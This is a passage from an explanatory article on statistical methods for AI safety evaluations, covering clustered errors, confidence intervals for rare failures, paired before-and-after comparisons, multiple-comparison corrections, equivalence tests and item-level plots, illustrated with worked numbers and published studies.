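For the 50 requests the correction hardly matters, but with three clusters it makes the interval 2.7 times as wide.

Clusters of unequal size need more care. MacKinnon and colleagues compare three variance formulas and report that the jackknife, which recomputes the result with each cluster left out in turn, typically gives the most reliable tests. It also shows whether the result depends heavily on one cluster. For regressions, they also recommend a wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters' residuals.

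A Bayesian model is another option for pass-or-fail scores. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated clustered tests with between 3 and 100 questions. In the small tests, neither naive nor clustered intervals from the usual formulas had the right coverage. The only method with the right coverage at every size was a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own success rate and estimates how much those rates differ. The simulated data came from the same kind of model, so the comparison favored it.

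None of these methods can make up for having too few clusters. A researcher with only three training seeds or four templates should report the result for each one and, if the budget allows, run more.

### Reporting items and clusters

Miller recommends that tables with clustered standard errors give the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Kaur also asks for the number of responses per prompt, the within-cluster correlation and the effective sample size. For the running example, a paper could write: "20% attack success rate (standard error 4.2 points, clustered by request; 500 scores from 50 requests in 10 wordings each; ρ = 0.5)." If cluster sizes differ, the paper should also give their range. A comparison of two models on the same items uses the same calculation on the score differences.

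The count of harmful results must use the same unit as the total. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that on four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with such a response. Readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

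Researchers also need to save each individual score with its cluster label. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, kept only the overall rates for some sets of 670 responses to 52 prompts. Resampling clusters requires the individual judgments, so the paper instead calculated these intervals as if it had only 52 scores. This is safe, but it makes the intervals roughly three and a half times as wide as 670 independent responses would give, and the individual scores might have justified narrower ones.

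## Intervals for small test sets and rare failures

With or without a clustering correction to the standard error, the researcher builds the interval by extending about two standard errors on each side of the average. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores varies from sample to sample in roughly a bell curve. Safety tests often have few items and hardly any failures, so the distribution of their averages can be far from bell-shaped.

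### Where the usual interval breaks down

Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to 100 requests. The observed rate p is 0, so the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 0 and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. But a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 100 requests 37% of the time.

With one failure in 50 requests, the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. The upper end is also too low, so replacing the negative end with zero does not fix the interval. A model that fails 7% of the time has a 13% chance of showing at most one failure in 50, yet 7% lies outside the interval. Any test of 20 or more items with one, two or three failures has an interval that extends below zero, which follows from the condition Bowyer and colleagues give for impossible limits.

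Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. For a true failure rate of 1%, the binomial distribution gives the following coverage for the usual 95% interval and for two alternatives, the Wilson and exact intervals:

| Items | Chance of seeing no failures | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 92% | 98% |
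| 300 | 5% | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 93% | 96% | 98% |

The usual interval formula is reliable only with enough failures as well as enough items. At a 1% failure rate, a test of 300 items should produce only three failures.

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage across a much wider range of rates. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 pass-or-fail items). That made 80,000 datasets, and they repeated the simulation five times. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

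The shortfall at the smaller sizes follows from the design. When true rates are spread evenly, every possible number of successes is equally likely, and the expected coverage is about 50% with 3 items, 77% with 10 and 87% with 30. With 3 items, half the datasets are all passes or all failures, so their intervals have no width. Most of the simulated rates are also far from 0 and 1, so for a safety test with rare failures, the 63% in the table is more relevant than the 92.5%.

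The same faults appeared in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition, where some models' intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%.

The bootstrap does not help, because resampling 100 zeros produces only zeros. It also had poor coverage in these simulations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against it as well, based on separate simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items.

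### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The usual formula computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is why it gives zero when the observed rate is zero. The Wilson interval instead asks of every candidate rate whether the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that the candidate rate implies. The rates that pass form the interval. Solving for its ends gives

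( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

For one failure in 50 items, the interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, with its center at 5.4%. For zero failures, the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.7% with 100 items.

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, is calculated from binomial probabilities, without a bell-curve approximation. Its upper end is the rate at which a result at or below the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which a result at or above the observed one would have that probability. Its coverage is at least 95% and usually higher, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

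A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the distribution after the test is Beta(1 + failures, 1 + passes), and the interval is its middle 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

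| Result | Usual | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0.5% to 10.4% |
| 20 of 200 | 5.8% to 14.2% | 6.6% to 14.9% | 6.2% to 15.0% | 6.6% to 14.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single pass rate. Both had close to the right coverage in their simulations, even in small samples, and each takes one or two lines of code.

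The uniform prior is debatable for safety because it implies that a new model is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 10%, which few people would believe of a model trained to refuse. When the simulated rates clustered around one value, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, though the problem faded as the data grew. A prior favoring low failure rates would give narrower intervals, but a developer who chose it would be assuming part of the conclusion. A common compromise is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes as performing well in small samples. For 0 failures in 100 trials, it lowers the interval's upper end to about 2.5%. A paper that reports a Bayesian interval should therefore name the prior.

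Opinions differ on the best non-Bayesian interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson for repeated runs of an agent and claims near-correct coverage with as few as three runs. In simulations for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Wilson's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. That paper prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the usual formula. Its coverage never fell below 92.5%, but for 0 of 100 the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.4%, which again includes negative rates.

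The Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 89% when failures are very rare. If the true rate is 0.17%, a test of 100 items will show no failures 84% of the time. If any failure appears, the interval's lower end is at least 0.18%, which is above the true rate, so coverage is only 84%. The exact interval is safer when a paper uses the lower end to argue that a model fails at least a certain percentage of the time. Wilson is a good default for an upper limit on a failure rate.

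### How far this contradicts Miller

Miller recommends using the central limit theorem for tests with "a large number of questions" but doesn't say how many count as large. In a planning example, Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, but that is because it takes about 969 to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of items, and the last row of the table shows that the choice of formula matters little even for 20 failures in 200. Their title mentions "a few hundred", but they decline to name an exact cutoff because it would depend on the data. They argue, convincingly for pass-or-fail failure rates, that a researcher cannot easily know in advance whether a test is large enough, while the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

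Miller's approach is more general, however, because the same few formulas cover partial scores, clusters and paired differences, whereas the Wilson and exact intervals apply only to independent pass-or-fail results. Ignoring dependence between results can distort an interval more than using the wrong formula. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, clustered bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals, and the paper plots whichever is wider.

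### Comparing two small counts

The usual formula can also make a weak comparison look statistically significant. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested how models adapt to a user's state, and human raters found violations of a minimum safety standard in 13 of 360 cases (3.6%, exact interval 1.9% to 6.1%). Violations occurred in six of 72 cases when the model received instructions on how to adapt, and in one of 72 without them. The usual interval for this difference of 6.9 points runs from 0.01 to 13.9 points, just excluding zero. The paper instead used Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals and gives −0.6 to 15.7 points. It reported the difference as a hypothesis for further study and did not claim that the instructions reduced safety.

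Bowyer and colleagues consider Newcombe's method sound but harder to implement. They recommend drawing a few thousand random values from each condition's Beta distribution, subtracting them in pairs and taking the middle 95% of the differences. This method treats the two sets of results as independent. They also offer a Bayesian method for two models tested on the same items, but Arawjo found that it performs worse with more than about 125 items.

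### One standard error or a 95% interval

Error bars on a chart may show one standard error on each side of the average, or a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. When the bell curve applies, a bar of one standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time. The two kinds of bar look the same, so the caption has to identify which one the chart uses.

Suppose one model complies with 10% of 200 harmful requests and another with 16%. Treating the two samples as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference, and the 95% intervals, 5.8% to 14.2% and 10.9% to 21.1%, overlap. Bars of one standard error, which run from 7.9% to 12.1% and from 13.4% to 18.6%, don't overlap, and many readers would conclude from them that the second model is worse.

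Overlap between intervals also doesn't reliably show whether two models differ. If the second model's rate were 18%, the 95% intervals would still overlap, but the p-value would be about 0.02. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that two 95% bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their rates.

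In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo criticizes AI developers for plotting error bars of one standard error and often leaving them unlabeled. In one caption, Anthropic wrote that the error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems" but not whether they were standard errors or intervals. The only exception Arawjo found was METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which plotted labeled 95% intervals on its chart of the length of tasks models can complete.

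Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses after each score. This works for rates well away from 0% and 100%, because readers can add and subtract twice the standard error to get an interval. For a rare failure, the same format can produce "2.0% (2.0%)", which gives an interval that goes below zero, or "0.0% (0.0%)", which makes the rate look certain. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) permits bars of one standard error if the paper says so, but warns against symmetric bars that imply negative error rates. The safest format for a rare failure is the count, the total and both ends of the interval.

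### What a zero count supports

Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of no failures in n independent tries, to 5% and solving for the true failure rate p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 100 items, the one-sided bound is 2.95%. The exact interval in the earlier table ended at 3.6% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance that the upper limit is too low. Either figure is acceptable if it is labeled as one-sided or two-sided.

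| Items, no failures | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 independent tries without a failure. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. The bound is still valid with fewer items, but it rules out very little.

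Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, criticizes safety benchmarks for sampling at most three responses per prompt. With 100 responses per prompt, the overall failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature zero. A prompt with that failure rate would pass three tries in a row 84% of the time.

The bound applies to the average failure rate per response. It is 5.8% for Nguyen and colleagues' result of 0 of 50 with Llama 2 7B. But if every request had a failure rate of only 0.7%, half of the requests would be expected to get a harmful answer within 100 responses each, which is about what Nguyen and colleagues later found.

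Repeated or reworded requests weaken the upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in 500 independent scores, the bound would be 0.6%. If the 500 scores come from 50 requests in ten wordings each, and the within-request correlation is 0.5, the effective sample size is 91 and the bound is 3.2%. The correlation has to be estimated from other data, because it can't be estimated from scores that are all zero. If it is unknown, counting only the 50 requests gives a cautious bound of 5.8%.

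Failures that the judge misses also count as passes. If the judge detects only 80% of harmful responses, the upper bound for 100 items with no observed failures rises from 3.0% to 3.7%. The bound is also higher for individual types of harm. If the 100 items cover ten types equally, the bound for each type is 26%.

Finding no failures after safety training is weak evidence of improvement if failures were already rare. A drop from three failures in 100 to none gives a p-value of 0.25 on Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts without relying on a bell-curve approximation. A drop to zero would reach the usual 5% threshold only if the model had failed at least six times before training.

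A paper can still report the result compactly. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, reports one zero as "0.0 [0.0, 2.1]" and explains that its intervals reflect sampling prompts from a larger pool. A safety paper could write: "We observed no harmful responses to 100 requests, with one response each (one-sided 95% upper bound 3.0%, if the requests were a random sample of similar ones)." The paper could not claim that the model never complies, or that the rate would stay below 3% against attackers who adapt their requests. Even for requests like those in the test, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 harmful responses per million.

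## Paired differences between two conditions

When a researcher tests a model before and after a change, both versions usually answer the same items. A paired analysis subtracts one score from the other on each item and analyzes the differences. This usually gives a smaller standard error than the simplest analysis, which treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of items. It also shows how many items improved and how many got worse.

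Suppose a developer sends 500 harmful requests to a model, applies a safety intervention and sends the same 500 again. Harmful responses fall from 60 to 45, or from 12% to 9%. The items divide like this:

| | Harmful after | Safe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful before | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Safe before | 10 | 430 | 440 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The intervention changed 25 items from unsafe to safe and 10 from safe to unsafe. These 35 items are discordant, meaning they pass in one condition and fail in the other.

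### The standard error of a difference

For two separate samples, the variance of the difference is the sum of the variances of the two rates. The standard errors here are 1.45 points before the intervention and 1.28 after it, so the unpaired standard error of the difference is √(1.45² + 1.28²), or 1.94 points. The reduction of 3.0 points is only 1.55 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points, so by this analysis the intervention might have had no effect.

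For the paired version, let a_i and b_i be the scores on item i before and after the intervention, with 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The paired difference d_i = a_i − b_i is 1 if only the response before the intervention was harmful, −1 if only the response after it was harmful, and 0 if the score didn't change. The average difference is the same 3.0 points, and its standard error is √(Var(d)/n).

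Each difference deviates from its average by the deviation of a_i minus the deviation of b_i. Squaring this and averaging over the items gives

Var(d) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive when the same items tend to be harmful in both conditions. If the two sets of results were unrelated, about 1.08% of the items (12% of 9%) would be harmful in both conditions. The actual share is 35 of 500, or 7%, so the covariance is 0.07 − 0.0108 = 0.0592. The variance of the differences is then 0.1056 + 0.0819 − 2 × 0.0592 = 0.0691, and the paired standard error is √(0.0691/500), or 1.18 points. Now z is 2.55, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. To get the same precision from two separate samples, the developer would need about 1,360 requests in each.

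Miller also writes the formula in terms of the correlation r between the two sets of scores:

SE_paired = √( SE_a² + SE_b² − 2r × SE_a × SE_b )

In the example, r is 0.64. Miller recommends publishing r and the paired standard error whenever a report compares models, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no new responses.

How much pairing helps depends on why the scores vary. Pairing cancels differences between items, but only if the same items are hard for both versions. It does not cancel the randomness in each response, which is independent between conditions. Pairing therefore helps a lot when a model resembles model A, which always fails the same requests, but does not help when comparing two versions of model B, which fails every request equally often. If the correlation were negative, the paired error would be larger than the unpaired one, but it would still be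 the correct one to report.

### Repaired and newly broken items

For pass-or-fail scores, the paired standard error depends only on the two discordant counts and n. Wang shows that the variance of the differences is the share of items that changed in one direction, plus the share that changed in the other, minus the square of the net difference. Here the variance is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691, as before.

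McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the same two counts. If the intervention had no net effect, each discordant item would be equally likely to be newly broken or repaired. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 35 such items would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10 in either direction, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.017.

The 465 items that did not change do not affect this p-value. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a new method fixed eight of 20 items and broke one. The exact p-value is 0.039, and it would be the same with 20,000 items and the same nine discordant ones. With fewer than six discordant items, the exact test cannot reach the 5% level.

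The paired z of 2.55 gives a p-value of 0.011, slightly below the 0.017 from McNemar's exact test, because the normal distribution only approximates the coin-toss distribution that the exact test uses. Wang shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap and tests like McNemar's nearly agree when there are many discordant items. The exact test is safer when there are few.

The same fall from 60 to 45 could have come from very different changes:

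| Repaired | Newly broken | Correlation r | Paired standard error | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.76 points | 0.00006 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.64 | 1.18 points | 0.017 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.61 points | 0.08 |
| 55 | 40 | −0.01 | 1.94 points | 0.15 |

If a paper reports only 12% and 9%, the reader cannot tell which row applies. In the running example, the net gain of 15 hides 10 new failures, so the report should give both the 25 repairs and the 10 new failures. The developer can then read the ten responses. If most of them involve weapons, the intervention may be unacceptable even though the average improved. The two counts also have different denominators. The intervention repaired 42% of the 60 requests that had gone wrong and broke 2.3% of the 440 that had not.

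The verdict on some items changes between runs even when the model stays the same. Two runs of model B on its 200 requests should show about 18 "repaired" requests and 18 "newly broken" ones. So 25 repairs would be weak evidence on their own, and the evidence for the intervention is the excess of repairs over new failures. Some of the ten new failures may also be due to chance, and the developer would have to send those requests to both versions several more times to find out.

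Retesting only the 60 requests that failed the first time would be misleading, because some will pass the second time by chance alone and none can change from passing to failing.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that two models can have nearly the same accuracy but get different items right. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 math problems, repeating the comparison with five different samples of calibration data. The two versions' accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.12% of the answers went from right to wrong from one version to the other, and 8.54% went from wrong to right. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons. Singh also collected 1,707 pairs of results from public records. The two models had identical accuracy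 in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

These tests measure ability, so the same ratios may not hold for refusals. But the same arithmetic applies. The closer two versions' average scores are, the less the net difference shows about how many items changed.

Both discordant counts fit easily in a results table. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals by models that accept images, prints them in every results table so that readers can recompute each exact test. It also gives an interval from the paired version of Newcombe's method, which adjusts for the correlation between conditions, as the usual paired interval does. For the running example, Newcombe's interval is about 0.7 to 5.5 points, very close to the usual 0.7 to 5.3. A full report of the example could read: "Harmful responses fell from 60 to 45 of 500 requests (reduction 3.0 points, paired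 95% interval 0.7 to 5.3; 25 repaired, 10 newly broken; exact McNemar p = 0.017)."

If a paper gives a paired interval but omits how many items changed in each direction, a reader can often estimate those counts, because the share of items whose outcome changed equals n × SE² plus the squared difference. *Workerville* (2026), a study of how organizational conditions affect the safety of AI agents, reports a rate that rose from 4.3% to 51.1% over 1,026 paired tasks, with an interval of 43.5 to 50.0 points for the increase. These figures imply that about half the tasks changed, and that only 12 to 21 changed in the opposite direction.

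### When the pairs come in clusters

Pairing handles the dependence between two scores on one item, but the differences on related items can still move together. Miller's clustered version for paired data is

SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

where d_ic is the difference on item i in cluster c and d̄ is the average difference. The sums include each item multiplied by itself, so the formula needs no separate term for the unclustered error.

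Suppose the 500 requests are 50 distinct requests, each written in ten wordings. A request's overall difficulty cancels out of the differences, so they are often less correlated within a request than the scores themselves. They are still seldom independent, because an intervention that fixes one wording will probably fix others. If the correlation between differences within a request is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, the standard error rises from 1.18 to 1.62 points, and z falls to 1.85. Any correlation above about 0.07 makes the result non-significant at the 5% level.

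*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports such design effects from a safety experiment. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and asked each version 30 questions about self-interested behavior, each in six wordings. Kaplan paired the two versions' answers to each wording and resampled whole questions to get the intervals. The design effect ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 in the six comparisons for which Kaplan reports it. With a design effect of 3, the paired error in the running example would be 2.0 points, slightly larger than the original unpaired error, and z would be only 1.47.

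McNemar's test has the same weakness, because it assumes that the discordant items are independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, ran three pairs of trials on each test scene, so it bases its conclusions on intervals from resampling whole scenes. It treats the McNemar p-values as secondary because they may be too small. For a safety test with paraphrases, it also works to average the differences within each request and run a t-test on the 50 averages.

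### More than two conditions

K models or interventions can be compared in K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six models give 15 comparisons. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive across many tests is much higher.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Juan Francisco Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. The six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive 19.2% of the time. The rate would be about 26% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

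The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It lowered the simulated rate to 4.2%. Holm's method offers the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

Mandujano Reyes then compared six open models, with six or seven billion parameters each, on 1,497 questions from all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three remained significant after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. A mixed model confirmed two of those three but gave the third a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. Whether that difference counts as significant therefore depends on which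 of two reasonable methods the researcher picks.

Pairing made less difference here than correction did. The unpaired tests also gave five significant pairs, although pairing reduced the standard error by about a fifth. That reduction implies a correlation of somewhat under 0.4, compared with 0.64 in the running example. Pairing should help most in before-and-after safety tests, because two versions of one model will probably agree on more items than models from different developers.

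Pairing mattered more for the overall test of whether the six models differ at all. An analysis of variance gave a p-value of 0.0005 when it accounted for which question each score came from, and 0.013 when it did not.

The three surviving differences may still look more certain than they are. The mixed model gives each subject the same effect for all six models, so it doesn't account for a model being unusually strong in law or physics. If the subjects are meant to represent a wider range of subjects, Miller's clustered formula for the differences would account for such strengths and could widen the intervals.

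Whether p = 0.017 in the running example is significant also depends on what else the developer tried. If this was the best of five interventions, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.01 and the result is not significant. A team therefore has to report how many comparisons it made, including those it left out of the tables.

Papers differ in whether they correct for multiple comparisons. *Workerville* applies Holm's method across all the contrasts in a table. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), which compares models with and without a safety prompt, applies no correction, describing its comparisons between models as exploratory. The robotics study also reports uncorrected results, but it identifies which conclusions a correction would threaten. This is more useful than a disclaimer alone, because readers can see that the main effect would hold and several marginal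 ones would not. Correction matters less when effects are as large as those in *Workerville*, where all nine comparisons of individual conditions remained significant after correction.

### What pairing requires and what it leaves in place

A paired analysis needs both scores for every item, with a label that links them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, kept the individual results for each condition but did not link them across conditions. Its test of one key comparison used three run averages. If it had saved an item number with each score, the test could have used 5,000 paired items with no extra model calls.

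When a paper reports only two averages, readers can use the ordinary standard error of one model's score as a rough substitute for the paired standard error of the difference. Wang found that the two were close across many tests and pairs of models. In the running example, this rule gives 1.45 points, between the correct 1.18 and the unpaired 1.94. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so nobody knows how well the rule works for refusals.

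Missing responses can also break the pairing. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) compared seven models on prompts that can lead them to produce malicious links. Only 637 of the 1,377 prompts got a completed response from every model, because content filters blocked some of the rest. An analysis of the 637 compares the models fairly on those prompts but leaves out the ones the filters blocked. *Scam2Prompt* reports results with and without the blocked prompts, which is the right approach when a filter is part of the product.

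Two conditions tested on the same items can still differ in other ways. Kaplan ran some fine-tuned models on different servers from the version they were compared with, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The paired interval does not include that variation.

The judge is a more serious problem, because its errors can shrink the measured difference even when its error rates are the same before and after the change. If a judge detects 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the false alarms cancel, but the measured difference is only 78% of the true one. Kaplan's argument that constant errors cancel in a comparison is therefore only partly right. Kaplan's own judge of medical advice detected 77% of known harmful answers, so the measured increases in harmful advice are probably too small as well.

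If the intervention changes how easy harmful responses are to detect, even the direction of the result can be wrong. Suppose the model actually gives 75 harmful responses both before and after the intervention, but adds polite warnings to them afterwards. A judge that catches 80% of the plain responses and 60% of the polite ones will count 60 harmful responses before and 45 after. All of the improvement in the running example could therefore come from the judge, and pairing would only make the false result look more precise. The developer should have people check a sample of responses from each condition, including ones the judge marked as safe.

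An experiment can also change the scoring method along with the condition. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Measured safety differed between the two forms by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the measurement as a whole and does not claim that the models became more or less safe.

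### Showing that two conditions are equivalent

Developers often want to show that a change did no harm, for example that a cheaper version of a model is as safe as the original. A non-significant difference does not show this, because the difference between almost any two models will be non-significant if the test is small enough. In the running example, the unpaired analysis was non-significant, but its interval included a reduction of 6.8 points, more than half of the original 12%.

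Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the two conditions differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests (TOST) then check whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in each direction. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

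In the running example, the 90% interval for the reduction runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, so the two versions are equivalent within ±5 points but not within ±2. The difference is also statistically significant. This does not conflict with equivalence at the wider margin, because a difference can be nonzero and still smaller than 5 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports the same combination for four models, whose scores differed significantly between the languages but by at most 4.8 points, well inside a margin of ±10.

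The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of ±5 points, a fall from 12% to 9% would count as no change, although it removes a quarter of the harmful responses. If a model gives harmful responses 1% of the time, the rate could triple and still be within a margin of ±2 points. Margins for rare failures have to be much smaller than the failure rate, and such small margins require far more items. It may also make sense to test only for an increase in harmful responses, since few people would object to a decrease.

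A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can almost always find one wide enough to contain them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, added a margin of ±7 points at a reviewer's suggestion, and all five of its comparisons fell within it. It labels the result exploratory because the margin was chosen after the data were collected and nobody had established that 7 points is negligible. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance. For Singh's own pair of compressed models, 1,000 items were too few to support a margin of ±2 points.

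Kaplan reports an equivalence bound rather than fixing a single margin. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, and readers can compare it with whatever margin they consider acceptable. In the running example, the bound is 4.9 points. When a Qwen model trained on 75% harmful data was compared with a version trained only on correct advice, the bound on the change in self-interested behavior was 2.9 points. When a Llama model trained on correct advice was compared with the unmodified model, the bound was 8.6 points, so that test could not exclude a substantial change. Developers should report this bound beside every claim of "no effect."

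Even a tight bound applies only to the condition tested. Kaplan's Qwen models reasoned step by step before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same 75% version gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct advice.

Two conditions can also have equivalent averages when many individual items changed in opposite directions. If an update repairs 50 of 500 items and breaks 50 others, the difference is zero and the 90% interval is ±3.3 points. The update counts as equivalent at a margin of ±5 points, although the verdict changed on a fifth of the items. Averaging across models can hide opposite changes too. Gringras tested six models inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a language model into an agent, and set a margin of ±2 points in advance. Two scaffolds each changed average safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant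 but within the margin. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

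## Scatter and difference plots with one point per item

Counts of repaired and newly broken items don't show how much each item changed. If a researcher collects several responses per item in each condition, every item has a rate for each condition, such as 7 harmful responses in 10 before an intervention and 2 in 10 after. A plot with one point per item then shows the size and direction of the change in each item's rate.

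### Three ways to draw the same differences

A before-and-after scatter plot puts each item's score before the intervention on the horizontal axis and its score afterwards on the vertical axis. Both axes need the same scale, and a diagonal line marks no change. When the score is a rate of harmful responses, items below the diagonal improved and items above it got worse. An item that goes from 70% to 20% lies 50 percentage points below the line.

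A ranked plot shows the difference for each item as a bar, sorted from the largest reduction to the largest increase. Readers can see how many items moved each way and whether a few large changes dominate. But the plot omits each item's starting value, so a fall from 100% to 80% looks the same as a fall from 20% to 0%.

The third plot puts the average of an item's two scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical. Medical researchers use it to compare two instruments that measure the same thing, and they call it a Bland-Altman plot or, as *Does technique matter* notes, a Tukey mean-difference plot. It is in effect the scatter plot rotated until the diagonal is horizontal, which makes small differences easier to see. If the difference is the score before minus the score after, improvements lie above zero.

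*Cardiac Output Monitoring*, a guide to validating heart monitors, recommends this plot because a correlation can mislead. If an intervention lowered every item's rate by 10 points, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 1, even though every item changed.

The usual version adds a horizontal line at the average difference and two more at the limits of agreement, which *TRIAGE*, an article on evaluating medical AI, gives as

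average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of the items fall between these limits if the differences follow a bell curve. The limits describe individual items, so they do not narrow as the test grows, but the confidence interval for the average difference does. In the *TRIAGE* example, method A reads 27 units lower than method B on average, but on a single case it could read 95 units lower or 41 higher. The points also slope downwards because the two methods disagree more on large values. In a safety test, a slope would suggest that the intervention had more effect on requests with high harmful rates than on those with low rates.

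Plotting the difference against the score before the intervention would be simpler, but it creates a slope even when nothing has changed. An item that happens to get an unusually high first score is further to the right and also shows a larger fall. With a for the score before and b for the score after, the covariances are:

Cov(a − b, a) = Var(a) − Cov(a, b)

Cov(a − b, (a + b)/2) = (Var(a) − Var(b))/2

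For two noisy runs of the same model, the first is positive and the second is zero on average. An intervention that brings the worst items down towards the others reduces the spread of the scores, so the second plot will correctly slope in that case.

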